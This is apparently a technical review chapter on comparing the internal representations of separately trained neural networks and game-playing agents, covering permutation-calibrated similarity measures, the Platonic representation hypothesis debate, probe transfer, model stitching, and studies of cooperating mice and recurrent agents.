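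Two agents with participation ratios of 100 would therefore score 0.20 on average over 501 situations, even if they had nothing in common. An agent with a single unit has a ratio of 1, so for four situations the formula gives the 1/3 found above. The average for RSA is zero, because a shuffle is equally likely to match any pair of situations with any other pair. Shi and colleagues also use a debiased version of CKA that averages zero. Scores from individual shuffles still vary around zero for both measures, so a researcher needs to know their spread.

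Researchers who don't know which layers to compare often compute the similarity of every layer in one network with every layer in the other and report the highest score, which inflates the results for deeper networks. Two six-layer transformers have 36 layer pairs, while two GRUs with one hidden state each have a single pair. If the chance scores were independent and normally distributed, the highest of 36 would on average be about 2.1 standard deviations above the mean. The transformers could therefore look more alike than the GRUs only because there were more scores to choose from. Neighbouring layers tend to have similar scores, which reduces the effect but doesn't remove it.

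### The permutation test

Gröger and colleagues correct for both effects by shuffling. The researcher keeps one agent's rows in order, shuffles the other's, computes the similarity again, and repeats this K times. The p-value is

p = (1 + number of shuffled scores at least as high as the real score) / (K + 1)

With 200 shuffles, the smallest possible value is 1/201, or about 0.005.

The p-value does not show how strong the similarity is, so Gröger and colleagues also calculate a calibrated score. They sort the real score and the K shuffled scores together and take the one at rank (1 − α)(K + 1), rounded up, as a threshold τ. For α = 0.05 and K = 200, this is the 191st of 201 scores. The calibrated score is

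calibrated score = max(0, (s − τ) / (s_max − τ))

where s is the real score and s_max is the highest possible score, usually 1. If an agent pair has a CKA of 0.35 and the threshold is 0.24, the calibrated score is 0.11 / 0.76, or about 0.14. Anything at or below the threshold becomes 0, while perfect similarity remains 1.

If the researcher reports the best score from many layer pairs, the shuffled scores must go through the same selection. Each shuffle applies one new order to all of the second network's layers, and the researcher records the highest score across the layer pairs. In a test with random data, Gröger and colleagues found that calibrating each layer pair separately and then taking the maximum still inflated the result. For the same reason, a researcher who reports an average over the 435 pairs formed by the thirty agents would shuffle each agent's rows independently and recompute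 the whole average each time.

A study that tests all 435 pairs individually must also correct for the number of tests. Gröger and colleagues use the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false positives among the pairs declared similar. With 200 shuffles and a 5% limit, the procedure would accept pairs with the smallest possible p-value only if at least 44 of the 435 pairs reached it. A study that expects only a few pairs to agree would therefore need many more shuffles.

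### Shuffling episodes instead of rows

Shuffling individual rows is valid only if the rows are interchangeable when the agents have nothing in common. Gröger and colleagues warn that when samples come in groups, shuffles must be restricted to preserve the dependence between samples. Rows from the same episode of a game form such a group, because an agent's hidden state after round 41 is usually close to its state after round 40.

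Shuffling individual rows can set the chance level far too low. Suppose a researcher records 50 episodes of 100 rounds, which gives 5,000 rows. Two unrelated agents have one unit each, and each unit takes a random value at the start of an episode and keeps it until the end. Their CKA will average about 0.02, because the recording contains only 50 independent values for each unit. Shuffling all 5,000 rows gives an average of 0.0002. If the units' values are normally distributed, about 84% of such unrelated pairs would pass a test with an intended false-positive rate of 5%.

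To avoid this, the researcher can shuffle whole episodes, for example by pairing one agent's response to episode 7 with the other's response to episode 31. The rounds stay in order within each episode, so the shuffled data keep the dependence between neighbouring rows. They also keep any similarity that arises only because both agents have played the same number of rounds. This is easy to do in the running game because every episode has 100 rounds.

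The balanced design in the previous section has only one row per history, so the researcher can instead shuffle within groups that have the same round number and last outcome. Of the two invented pairs of agents in that section, the pair that shared only round number had a CKA of 0.99. It would still score about 0.99 after every shuffle, so the test would correctly find no evidence of a shared social variable. The pair with an identical code for contribution history (H) scored only 0.01, but its shuffled scores would be even lower, so the test could detect the agreement. The raw score would understate that agreement, so measuring its strength still requires removing the nuisance variables.

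Keshari's results show how strongly time alone can affect a score. ProcGen is a set of video games with automatically generated levels. Keshari compared a network's activations on 1,024 observations from its training levels with its activations on 1,024 from new levels. Keshari points out that this comparison was invalid because the rows did not correspond to the same inputs. The scores were still 13 to 86 standard deviations above the average for shuffled rows.

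In a control experiment on one game, CKA was 0.26 when Keshari compared training levels with new levels at matching time steps, and 0.25 when both sets came from training levels. Shuffling one side's rows reduced both scores to about 0.04. The similarity therefore came from aligning the time steps and had nothing to do with whether the levels were new. In the same game, one network design's raw score was 3.44 times another's, but only 1.14 times after Keshari divided each score by its own chance level. The first design had a higher participation ratio, which raised its chance level. This control compared each network with itself, but comparing two separately trained agents could lead to the same mistake if both encode time.

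### Baseline agents

Shuffling removes the correspondence between two agents' rows, so any common response to the inputs can raise their similarity above the shuffled level. Two untrained GRUs would probably pass this test if both retained some trace of the last outcome. To find out whether learning about partners made the agents alike, we need to compare them with other agents.

Untrained agents are the simplest baseline, and they also serve as a control for probes. The similarity between them on the same recorded histories shows how much agreement comes from the inputs and the network's design. There is good reason to include them, because Maheswaranathan and colleagues found that an activation function could make trained and untrained networks resemble each other.

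Agents trained without a partner are a stricter baseline. The simplest version replaces the partner's moves with independent flips of a fair coin. These agents see the same kinds of observation and learn from the same payoffs, but past flips don't help them predict the next one. Their own moves don't affect the coin either, so they should learn to always withhold. Their hidden states may therefore differ from those of cooperators simply because the two groups behave differently.

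A second group of agents could share reward equally with the coin-tossing partner (s = 0.5 in the earlier formula), which makes contributing the best choice in every round. Comparing both groups with the agents that had real partners would help to separate the effect of behaviour from the effect of learning about a partner. Neither group would match conditional cooperators exactly, since those have to respond to their partners' moves.

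| Comparison | What similarity above it would suggest |
|---|---|
| Rows shuffled freely | The agents respond to something in the inputs in the same way |
| Rows shuffled within round number and last outcome | They have something in common about earlier rounds |
| Untrained agents | Training made them more alike |
| Agents trained with a coin-tossing partner | Learning from partners with predictable habits made them more alike |

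Reinforcement learning researchers already use similar baselines for performance. Keshari measured how well a random policy did on every set of levels, and ProcGen's designers took their lowest reference score from an agent trained without seeing the screen. In the ProcGen game Heist, Keshari's agents completed about 29% of new levels, compared with about 32% for random play. A study of representations should also check that its agents outperform random play, because an agent that has not learned the game can't show what learning produces.

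### The Platonic and Aristotelian hypotheses

Beating these baselines would show that agents agree more than chance or their design can explain, but not that they agree closely enough to count as converged. Researchers who study large models have been arguing about the right standard since Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis in 2024. According to this hypothesis, networks converge on a common representation of the world as they get larger and learn from more data, even if some learn from images and others from text.

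Huh and colleagues' main measure was neighbour overlap, the share of each input's k nearest neighbours that two networks have in common:

overlap = average over inputs of (number of common neighbours) / k

Two unrelated networks score k / (n − 1) on average, regardless of their width. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) describes the original experiment, which gave vision models 1,024 images from Wikipedia and language models the captions, with k set to 10. Overlap rose with the performance of the language model. When Koepke and colleagues repeated the measurement with one vision model and one language model, they obtained 0.135, compared with a chance level of about 0.01. A score of 0.135 means that the two models shared between one and two neighbours out of ten on average.

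Gröger and colleagues compared 204 pairs of vision and language models on the same 1,024 inputs, taking the highest score over all layer pairs. Before calibration, CKA correlated at 0.86 with the ranking of the language models by capability. Calibration reduced this to 0.45, while the correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. Further tests suggested that the models agreed on which inputs were neighbours but not on how far apart they were. Gröger and colleagues therefore proposed the Aristotelian representation hypothesis, which claims only that networks converge on the same local neighbourhoods.

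The effect of width may be partly real, however. Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, model a representation as a sum of directions, one for each input attribute. A wider network has more room to keep these directions nearly perpendicular, so they interfere less and the similarities between inputs depend more on which attributes they share. Under this model, wider networks would become more alike. The model also explains why neighbourhoods can agree when geometry does not. Two inputs that share many attributes will be close in both networks, but each network may weight the attributes differently.

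Bangachev and colleagues also found that language models and text-embedding models agreed more about common words than about rare ones. If the same pattern holds for agents, they should agree most about the kinds of partners they met often in training. A study of the running game could check this by reporting similarity separately for common and rare histories.

Koepke and colleagues argue that even the evidence for shared neighbourhoods is weaker than it seems. In a set of 1,024 images, the nearest neighbour of a car may be only vaguely related to it because the set contains nothing closer. With millions of images, a vision model might find a car in the same pose, while a language model finds a caption about the same make of car. When they searched for neighbours among 15 million inputs, the overlap between image and text models at k = 10 fell from 0.135 to 0.008. The overlap stayed stable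 when they kept k at one hundredth of the number of inputs. It did not collapse between two image models or two text models. They conclude that image and text models agree on broad categories but not on the finer structure within them.

When k is fixed, neighbour overlap depends on the number of situations compared, even if the agents stay the same. In the running game, suppose two agents both separate generous partners from selfish ones, with half of the histories in each group, but arrange the histories within each group in unrelated ways. With k = 10, their overlap would be about 0.32 over 64 histories and 0.03 over 640. If k were always one hundredth of the number of histories, the overlap would stay at about 0.02 for any large set.

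*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) objects to the Aristotelian hypothesis for a different reason. Neighbour overlap is local and ignores exact distances, while CKA is global and depends on them, so when their results differ, we cannot tell which of these two properties is responsible. The paper adds a global measure that ignores exact distances. For each network, it finds the minimum spanning tree, the set of n − 1 links that connects all n inputs with the smallest total length, and then counts the links that two networks have in common. All 204 model pairs scored significantly above chance on both this measure and neighbour overlap, and the two measures had a rank correlation of 0.968.

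You and colleagues then gave less weight to shared neighbours or links when the networks disagreed about their length. Under a moderately strict requirement, the average score fell to 39% of its original value for neighbours and 35% for spanning trees. Under a stricter one, both fell to about 6%, and the tendency for more capable models to agree more also weakened. They conclude that models converge on which inputs are related, both locally and globally, but much less on how far apart those inputs are.

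### Ordering the standards

Shi and colleagues respond that these studies reach different conclusions partly because they apply standards of different strength. If two networks agree exactly by one standard, they also agree by every weaker one. The table lists the main standards from strongest to weakest.

| What must match exactly | Measure | What can still differ |
|---|---|---|
| All distances | Direct comparison of the distances | A rotation of the hidden states |
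| All distances, up to one scaling factor | Linear CKA | Also the overall scale |
| The order of all distances | RSA with a rank correlation | Also how much longer one distance is than another |
| Each input's k nearest neighbours | Neighbour overlap | Also the arrangement beyond the neighbours and their order |

Agreement on the spanning tree is also weaker than agreement on the order of all distances, and it neither implies nor follows from agreement on neighbour sets. The Platonic hypothesis is about the top row of the table, but Huh and colleagues' main evidence for it comes from the bottom row.

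The difference between the rows can be extreme. Suppose one agent stores only H, in a single unit. A second agent stores H in the same way but also has 64 other units, each of which becomes very active in a different one of the 64 test situations. These extra units add the same amount to every squared distance, so the order of the distances doesn't change and the neighbour overlap is 1. Linear CKA is only about 0.13, almost exactly what the formula for shuffled rows predicts for this pair, so someone who measured only CKA would conclude that the agents had nothing in common.

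Shi and colleagues also question how each study interpreted its evidence. Every minimum spanning tree links each input to its nearest neighbour, and these links made up about 88% of the links that vision and language models shared. Spanning-tree overlap therefore mostly measures nearest neighbours again. The models usually shared more of the other links than expected by chance, but Shi and colleagues could not establish that the number of these other shared links grew with model size.

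They attribute at least part of the collapse that Koepke and colleagues found to the finer scale of comparison. When they enlarged a set of images from 256 to 16,384 and kept k at 10, the median overlap between vision and language models fell from 0.091 to 0.0085. Language models that differed only in their seeds showed almost no decline. This suggests that a study of agents with identical inputs and architectures can set a higher standard of agreement than a comparison of image and language models.

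Finally, Shi and colleagues found that the calibration used by Gröger and colleagues can reverse the trend in similarity with model size. The threshold for the best layer pair follows the layers with the highest participation ratios, and it can rise faster with model size than the similarity does. In the LLaMA-1 family of language models, the correlation between size and CKA was 0.68 before calibration and −0.85 after it, though this result is only suggestive because it comes from three model sizes. In another family, Pythia, the correlation barely changed. When Shi and colleagues compared layers fixed in advance and prepared the data as Huh and colleagues had, the calibrated trend kept its original direction in all four families they tested. They conclude that global convergence remains an open question.

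The measurements conflict less than the hypotheses. All these studies found that image and text models share more neighbours than chance would explain, at least on small sets of inputs, and none showed close agreement on distances. The dispute is mostly about whether this counts as convergence and whether global agreement grows with model size.

The right standard of agreement for the thirty agents depends on the claim. Neighbour overlap at a large k could support the claim that the agents sort partners into the same broad kinds. Claiming that they have the same graded representation of generosity would also require agreement at a small k, and claiming that they share a geometry would require agreement on distances.

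### Fixing the standard in advance

A researcher who tries several standards can usually find one that gives the preferred answer, sometimes just by preparing the data differently. Shi and colleagues measured how similarity to vision models changed with size in the BLOOMZ family of language models. When they limited extreme activations and then scaled each representation to the same length, the correlations with size were 0.70 for CKA and 0.84 for neighbour overlap. Without the limit on extreme activations, the correlations were −1.00 and −0.92.

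The practical rule is to fix the measure, layer, sample size and threshold before looking at any similarity scores, along with the preparation of the data and the method of shuffling. For the running game, a plan might specify:

- Layers: the GRU's hidden state, the LSTM's hidden state with its memory cell, and the transformer's last layer before the output.
- Situations: the 640 balanced histories, with round number and last outcome removed.
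- Measures: debiased linear CKA, and neighbour overlap at k = 6 and k = 64.
- Chance level: shuffles within groups that have the same round number and last outcome.
- Threshold: similarity above that of untrained agents and of agents trained with a coin-tossing partner, by an amount chosen beforehand.

The average similarity between seeds of the same architecture is a useful upper reference for comparisons between architectures. Koepke and colleagues use pairs of models with the same type of input for a similar purpose.

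The plan should also state how often agents must meet the standard. For example, Shi and colleagues compared separately trained linear autoencoders, which are simple networks that compress their inputs and then reconstruct them. They required each pair to have a CKA of at least 0.99. With ordinary gradient descent, none of 48 pairs met this standard at any finite sample size they tried, because the initial weights affected the final geometry. With a penalty on large weights, pairs met it reliably when trained on at least 4,096 examples. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that the 0.99 threshold was a choice, and a lower one might have given a different result for ordinary training.

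They called agreement reliable if they could be 95% confident that more than 90% of pairs would meet the standard. To keep the evidence independent, they counted only pairs with no network in common, so ten seeds of one architecture provide five pairs. Even if all five met the standard, a researcher could be 95% confident only that more than about 55% of pairs would. Reaching 90% would require all of 29 pairs to meet it, which means training 58 agents under the same conditions. A study with ten seeds per architecture can estimate the average similarity and compare it with the baselines, but it cannot show that agreement is reliable in this sense.

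## Testing whether a probe transfers between agents

Probe transfer tests whether two agents represent a single variable in the same way, while CKA and neighbour overlap compare whole patterns of hidden states. A researcher trains a linear probe for contribution history (H) on one agent, then applies it to a second agent, usually after using an alignment map to convert the second agent's hidden states into the first agent's format. If the probe still works, the agents encode H alike, apart from any differences the map removed, so the strength of this evidence depends on the map.

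### The protocol

The agents again replay recorded histories with learning switched off. Let a and b be the hidden states of agents A and B after the same rounds. The researcher divides the episodes into three sets and takes three steps:

1. On the first set, train a probe on agent A: Ĥ = p · a + k.
2. On the second set, fit a matrix M and a constant vector c that bring Mb + c as close as possible to a. This step does not use H.
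3. On the third set, apply A's probe to B's mapped states: Ĥ = p · (Mb + c) + k.

The formula in step 3 is a linear probe on B, with weights Mᵀp. If the researcher chose M to make the predictions of H accurate, they would in effect be training a new probe on B and would learn nothing about A. Step 2 therefore leaves H out, even though anyone can calculate it from the record of play.

Two comparisons help interpret the transferred score. The upper reference is the score of B's own probe, trained on the first set, because with enough data no linear map can do better. A transferred R² of 0.60 is nearly perfect if B's own probe reaches 0.62, but mediocre if it reaches 0.95. For the lower reference, the researcher replaces B with an untrained network of the same design and fits the map again. Even an untrained network may retain some history, which the map could turn into A's code for H.

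The test has to use new episodes because a linear map between 128-unit agents can easily overfit. Even if the two agents' hidden states were unrelated, a linear regression on 640 histories would explain about 20% of the variance in the data used to fit it, and a regression on 64 averaged situations would fit perfectly. A's probe may work on B even if B's doesn't work on A, so the thirty agents provide 870 ordered pairs to test.

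### Ordering the maps by freedom

The table lists the main kinds of map from least to most flexible. Each kind includes those above it as special cases.

| Map | Differences between agents that it can remove | Adjustable values for 128 units |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0 |
| Permutation | The order of the units | A choice of order |
| Rotation or reflection | Also how variables are mixed across units, as long as distances stay the same | 8,128 |
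| General linear | Also how strongly each variable affects the hidden state | 16,384 |
| Nonlinear | Also curved codes | No fixed limit |

Applying a probe without a map should fail because the order of the units is arbitrary. *Measured or Real?* (2026) gives an example with image classifiers that differed only in their seeds. On a standard set of photographs, the average correlation between features with the same position in two networks was 0.005 before alignment and 0.902 after the best rotation or reflection.

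A permutation map pairs each unit of one agent with a unit of the other. *Latent States in Neural Networks* pairs units by their incoming and outgoing weights, using an algorithm that minimizes the total mismatch. Agents with different architectures don't have comparable weights, but a researcher can match their units by activity on the shared histories instead. Requiring individual units to match is a strict test. *Beyond Coordinate Gauge* (2026) cites earlier work in which only 1–5% of neurons met a threshold for universality across five separately trained GPT-2 language models. In an older study of image networks, groups of units covered the same low-dimensional spaces in different networks, although the individual units did not match.

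Rotations and reflections preserve all distances between situations, so fitting one removes much the same differences that RSA and linear CKA ignore. If A's probe works after such a map, H must have a similar position and strength among the variables that both agents encode. The standard way to fit the map is orthogonal Procrustes analysis, which finds the matrix Q that minimises the total squared difference between Qb and a, subject to QᵀQ = I. If one agent has fewer units, the researcher can pad its activations with zeros.

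Relative representations remove similar differences without fitting a map. *Relative Representations Enable Zero-Shot Latent Space Communication* (Moschella, Maiorca and colleagues, 2022) replaces each hidden state with a list of its cosine similarities to a fixed set of reference inputs, called anchors. Rotating, reflecting or uniformly rescaling the hidden states leaves these cosines unchanged, but adding a constant vector to every hidden state can change them, so a researcher should centre the hidden states first. The paper tests the method on two sets of word vectors, learned by different methods from different text. With 300 words as anchors, switching to relative representations raised the average cosine similarity between the two vectors for the same word from 0.01 to 0.86. In the running game, the anchors could be a few hundred recorded histories. The researcher would train the probe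 on A's cosines and apply it directly to B's.

### An example with two variables

Suppose z is a social variable, such as the partner's generosity, and w is some other variable. They are independent, and each has an average of 0 and a variance of 1. Both agents have two units:

A's state = (3z, w)

B's state = (w, w + 0.5z)

A's probe computes z by dividing A's first unit by 3. A linear map recovers z exactly from B, because B's second unit minus its first is 0.5z. Multiplying this difference by 6 gives A's first unit, and B's first unit gives A's second.

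The best orthogonal map is a reflection. It replaces A's first unit with

−0.371 × (B's unit 1) + 0.928 × (B's unit 2) = 0.464z + 0.557w.

The correlation of this mixture with z is 0.464 / √(0.464² + 0.557²), or 0.64. An orthogonal map cannot stretch one direction and shrink another, so it cannot isolate the weak trace of z in B from the much stronger w.

| Map | Correlation of the transferred probe with z | Correlation with w of a transferred probe for w |
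|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.89 |
| Permutation | 0.45 | 1 |
| Rotation or reflection | 0.64 | 0.99 |
| General linear | 1 | 1 |

The perfect score in the last row supports the claim that both agents encode z linearly. The score of 0.64 shows that they encode it with different geometry, since z is the largest source of variation in A but a minor one in B. The near-perfect scores for w show that two agents can encode one variable similarly and another differently.

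Under the orthogonal map, the transferred probe's R² for z is only 0.25, although the squared correlation between its predictions and z is 0.41. The probe was calibrated to A's large values of z, so its predictions for B are too small, and they also partly reflect w. A study should report both numbers to separate errors of scale from errors of direction.

The result also depends on how we prepare the data. If we first scale every unit to a variance of 1, the correlation under the orthogonal map rises from 0.64 to 0.85. If we instead whiten the states, transforming them so that every direction has the same variance, it rises to 1. Whitening removes the differences in variance that the orthogonal map was supposed to preserve, so using both is as permissive as using a general linear map.

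### Why a linear map proves little

A general linear map can carry any variable that is linearly present in both agents. The map is a regression that predicts each of A's units from B's state, and A's probe adds up those predictions with weights p. This gives the same result as predicting the output of A's probe directly from B's state. If the output of A's probe equals H, the transferred probe is B's own probe for H. This also holds when the regression penalises large weights, provided the penalty is the same for every unit.

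Success with a general linear map may therefore show only that H is decodable from both agents. Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, demonstrate this with artificial data. They simulated two sets of hidden states, with 64 and 128 dimensions, that shared eight variables and each had up to 56 dimensions of unrelated variation. They trained five probes on the first set and fitted maps on 5,000 unlabelled pairs. With all 56 unrelated dimensions present, the general linear map transferred with an accuracy of 0.990 for concepts that the five probes covered and 0.989 for a concept that they did not.

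Lee and Kondor propose mapping only the directions that affect at least one of the original probes. Accuracy then stayed at 0.991 for the concepts those probes covered but fell to 0.519, close to chance, for the concept they did not cover. The restriction is useful for checking whether a set of probes covers a new concept, but it does not test whether two networks share that concept, because both sets of hidden states contained the concept that failed to transfer.

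A general linear map can provide stronger evidence if we look at the probe's errors. Suppose A's probe for H is imperfect because the weight A gives to old contributions decays faster than it does in the definition of H. The probe's estimate will then change too much after a recent betrayal. If B's states predict these errors on new episodes, and the states of untrained networks do not, then A and B share a particular way of summarising the past, not just a correlation with H.

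Nonlinear maps are even more permissive. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) tries to align the steps of a simple algorithm for handling names with the hidden states of Pythia-410m, a language model. Nonlinear maps achieved perfect alignment for most of five training seeds. The paper also fitted maps on one set of names and tested them on another. In this test, even complex maps could not align an untrained network with the algorithm, but a nonlinear map still aligned the trained network perfectly, and a linear map aligned it reasonably well. These maps connect an algorithm to a network rather than one agent to another, but the same precaution would help in the running game, where a researcher could fit the map on some kinds of partner and test it on partners with different habits.

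### Fitting the map on non-social situations

A stricter test fits the map on data in which the social variable never changes. For H, the researcher could use histories in which the partner always contributes, so that H stays at 1 while the round number, the agent's own moves and both players' rewards vary. These data contain no direct information about how B's code for H corresponds to A's. If A's probe still works on B when partners vary, H probably has the same relation to the other variables in both agents.

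A failed transfer is harder to interpret. In the example above, holding z at 0 makes A's state (0, w) and B's state (w, w). Infinitely many linear maps from B's states to A's fit these data perfectly and differ only in how they treat z. Standard software returns the one with the smallest weights, which always sets A's first unit to 0. The transferred probe then gives the same prediction in every situation, even though B encodes z and another linear map would recover it.

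An orthogonal map does better here only because there are so few dimensions. Once it has matched the direction of w in the two agents, each agent has one direction left, so the map must pair those two directions. The transferred probe's correlation with z is then either 1 or −1, and the data cannot determine which. If non-social situations fixed 20 of the 128 directions in a pair of real agents, the other 108 could be matched in any way that preserves distances.

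When this test fails, the agents may encode H differently, or the mapping data may not have determined the relevant part of the map. To help tell these apart, a researcher can run the same test on A and a copy of A with its units reordered. The copy encodes H as A does except for the order of the units, so if the probe also fails to transfer between them, its failure between A and B is not evidence that A and B encode H differently.

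A probe for H could also transfer because H is correlated with expected reward. Reward varied in the mapping data, so if both agents encoded reward similarly, a probe that relied partly on reward would transfer on test histories where H and reward are correlated.

### Stitching agents together

Model stitching connects the first part of one network to the last part of another, sometimes through an alignment map, and measures how well the combined network performs. The last part acts as the probe, but the map has to preserve all the information that part uses for the task, not just a single variable.

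In *R3L*, the earliest study described here, Ricciardi, Maiorca and colleagues (2024) used PPO to train agents to drive a car around a track from images. They divided each agent into an encoder, which turns images into features, and a controller, which turns features into actions. Complete agents scored 829 on average (standard deviation 54). When the researchers joined an encoder to a controller from an agent with a different seed, without a map between them, the average fell to 175 (standard deviation 304), even though both agents had learned the same task on the same green background.

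Training on more varied images did not solve the problem. Agents trained on several background colours scored 839 on green when intact, but −67 when stitched to one another. Relative representations raised the stitched score to 781 (± 108) for agents trained on green. However, the controllers had to learn from these representations, and training them this way removed some of the differences between agents. The result is therefore weaker evidence about ordinary agents.

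In *Mapping representations in Reinforcement Learning via Semantic Alignment for Zero-Shot Stitching*, Ricciardi, Maiorca and colleagues (2025) stitched one ordinary agent's encoder to another's controller without retraining either. They obtained pairs of matching observations by replaying the same actions in two versions of an environment or by recolouring the images, and used the pairs to fit an affine map (a linear map plus a constant). When the encoder and controller had been trained on the green version with different seeds, the stitched agents scored 822 on average, almost the same as intact agents.

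The same method worked poorly in LunarLander, a spacecraft-landing game. Stitched agents scored 19 on average, compared with −413 without a map and 221 for intact agents. Yet the map raised the average cosine similarity between matching states from at most 0.30 to at least 0.92 in both games. Ricciardi and colleagues suggest that even a small mismatch can send the spacecraft off course and crash it. Average similarity can therefore be high even when there are errors in the few directions that most affect behaviour.

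In *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) used small nonlinear adapters to join layers from pairs of networks that predict how an environment will respond to an action. The networks in each pair used different pretrained vision models. A planner then used the combined networks to choose actions. With three layers from each network, the planner succeeded in 72–90% of trials in a simple maze, but in 0–64% in an environment with a wall.

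In the second environment, starting with a network based on the vision model DINOv2 and finishing with one based on another, MAE, gave a success rate of 42%, while the reverse order gave 2%. Li and colleagues attribute this mainly to the MAE network's weaker planning ability, since an adapter cannot supply information that the first network lacks. If transfer between two game-playing agents works in only one direction, the researcher should check whether one agent has learned less than the other before concluding that their codes differ.

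### Moving probes between language models

Language models provide more direct evidence about probes. In *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) fitted affine maps between smaller and larger models from the same family. They trained a probe on Pythia-70m and applied it, without retraining, to mapped states from Pythia-160m. Averaged over eight classification datasets, the transferred probe was about as accurate as one trained on the larger model. Because the map was affine, this mainly shows that the same categories are linearly decodable from both models.

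Chen and colleagues also stitched the models together, so that GPT-2 small performed the first half of the calculation and GPT-2 medium the second. The average prediction error was 3.08, compared with 2.77 for the medium model alone and 3.07 for the small one, so the map preserved about as much information as the small model had. Mapping the small model's states to the medium model and back caused almost no loss, but this is not evidence that the models have similar representations, because the researchers trained the two maps to undo each other, which would be possible even if the representations were unrelated.

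Features related to sentence structure, such as one that responds to the last comma in a list, transferred fairly consistently. Features related to meaning tended to transfer either very well or hardly at all. The running game has no direct equivalent, but we might similarly find that the last outcome transfers reliably between agents, while how well H transfers varies from pair to pair.

Lee and Kondor trained probes on Qwen-2.5-7B and used unlabelled pairs of states to map the probes to other models, including Mistral-7B and an untrained network. The table gives the AUROC, which is the probability that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one (0.5 is chance).

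| Concept | Qwen, original probe | Mistral, transferred | Untrained network, transferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 0.976 | 0.926 | 0.580 |
| Jailbreaking (attempts to bypass safety rules) | 0.974 | 0.669 | 0.522 |
| Harmful content | 0.791 | 0.773 | 0.632 |
| Sentiment | 0.975 | 0.972 | 0.511 |
| Moderation | 0.890 | 0.820 | 0.512 |

The untrained network's low scores show that shared inputs and a flexible map cannot by themselves explain the transfer to Mistral. For harmful content, however, the untrained network reaches 0.632 and Qwen's own probe only 0.791, so about half of the apparent success above chance does not depend on training. The weak result for jailbreaking could mean that Mistral encodes the concept differently or less clearly, and only Mistral's own probe could distinguish these explanations.

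The experiment also shows that a map can transfer a probe poorly when it was built without that probe's concept. Lee and Kondor built a restricted map from probes for eight concepts and used it to transfer a probe for a ninth, privacy violations. The transferred probe's AUROC on Mistral was 0.677, compared with 0.929 using a general linear map. A researcher who tried only the restricted map might have concluded that the models represent privacy violations differently.

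When models have many layers, researchers must also decide which layers to map to each other. Sudakov, Bar-Shalom and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps*, learned this matching as part of the map. For each layer of the model that has the probe, the map takes a weighted average of the other model's layers, with weights that depend on the input, and then applies a nonlinear transformation. They fitted such maps for 42 ordered pairs of seven language models, using about a thousand conversations.

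They then transferred probes that detect whether a model is about to give a false answer. The average AUROC was between 0.66 and 0.69, depending on the relative sizes of the models, compared with 0.55–0.66 for other methods. The map usually reconstructed each layer's hidden states from several neighbouring layers of the other model, and was less accurate when limited to one. A failed transfer between two chosen layers may therefore result from the choice of layers. But a map that can choose among layers for every input is also more flexible, so its success is weaker evidence that the models share a code.

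### Applying the test to small game-playing agents

The driving and landing agents had no recurrent memory and no partner. Stitching their encoders to other controllers tested whether the encoders extracted similar features from the latest images. In the running game, the observations are so simple that an encoder has little to do, and the test has to examine memory.

Stitching B's memory to A's output layer would be a weak test. Because A has only two possible actions, its policy depends on a single weighted sum of its hidden state. A map from B's hidden state to A's could therefore pass by getting only this sum right. A more demanding test would transfer the memory mid-episode. After B has observed 50 rounds, the researcher maps its hidden state into A and lets A play the remaining 50, updating the state with its own weights. A's choices should then resemble those it would have made after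 observing the first 50 rounds itself. To pass, the mapped memory must work with A's update rules as well as its output layer.

The small number of actions also limits what we can infer from identical behaviour. Lee and Kondor prove that if two networks produce the same outputs for every input, an invertible linear map connects their final hidden states. Their proof requires the output layer to depend on every direction of the hidden state. This is plausible for a language model, which has an output for each of tens of thousands of words and word fragments. An agent with two actions and one estimate of future reward has only three outputs, so its hidden state can vary along at least 125 of its 128 directions without changing them. Even if two such agents always make the same choices, we therefore need to test whether a linear map connects their hidden states.

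Game-playing agents make this test easier in some ways. Recorded rounds can supply any number of exactly matched situations, whereas Ricciardi and colleagues note that matching observations are hard to collect in highly random environments. Each GRU has a single hidden state, so researchers have to choose layers only in comparisons with transformers. The agents are also small enough for a researcher to fit maps for all 870 ordered pairs and do the same with untrained networks.

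For each variable and ordered pair of agents, a study could report the transferred score under a permutation, an orthogonal map and a general linear map, alongside the scores of B's own probe and the untrained baseline. The orthogonal map suits the main test of a common geometry because it doesn't require individual units to match but still preserves the relative strength of the variables. The choice of map and the scaling of the units should be set in advance. If the probe transfers, changing B's hidden state along the mapped direction and observing its choices would show whether B uses the variable as A does.

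## What studies of socially interacting agents have measured

Researchers who have examined the internal activity of interacting agents have usually tested whether one agent represents the other at all. Two of the closest studies come from a laboratory at the University of California, Los Angeles, that records brain activity in mice and trains artificial agents on similar tasks. In a third study, researchers measured the similarity between language models and then had them play games together. None of the three studies tests whether separately trained agents encode a partner in the same way, but each provides part of what such a test would need.

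### Partner position in mice and recurrent agents

In *Neural basis of cooperative behavior in biological and artificial intelligence systems* (2026), Jiang, Gu and colleagues trained pairs of mice, separated by a transparent, perforated divider, to poke their noses into ports at nearly the same time. Both mice received water if their pokes fell within a time window, which the researchers shortened from 3 seconds to 0.75 seconds during training. If only one mouse poked, neither received water. About three quarters of the pairs learned to coordinate better than chance. Their success dropped when an opaque divider hid the partner, so the mice were not just poking at regular intervals.

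The researchers then built a version of the task for artificial agents. Two agents move around a grid of 8 × 8 tiles, each in its own half, and have to reach a "nose-poke" tile and then a "water" tile. These tiles change position after every success, which prevents the agents from relying on a fixed routine. Each agent has a recurrent network with 256 units and learns by PPO without sharing any weights with its partner. In the cooperative version, the reward is

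4 × (correct trials) − 0.5 × (misses) − 0.1 × (steps)

where a correct trial requires both agents to poke within two time steps of each other and then drink. A miss costs as much as five steps and a success is worth forty, so it pays to wait for a partner who is still on the way.

Jiang and colleagues trained ten pairs of agents in two phases. In the first, non-cooperative phase, each agent could earn its reward alone. In the second, cooperative phase, each agent needed its partner to earn a reward, and the agents learned to pause or back away when the partner was still far from its port. Removing the partner's location from an agent's input reduced the number of correct trials in the cooperative phase but had no effect in the non-cooperative phase.

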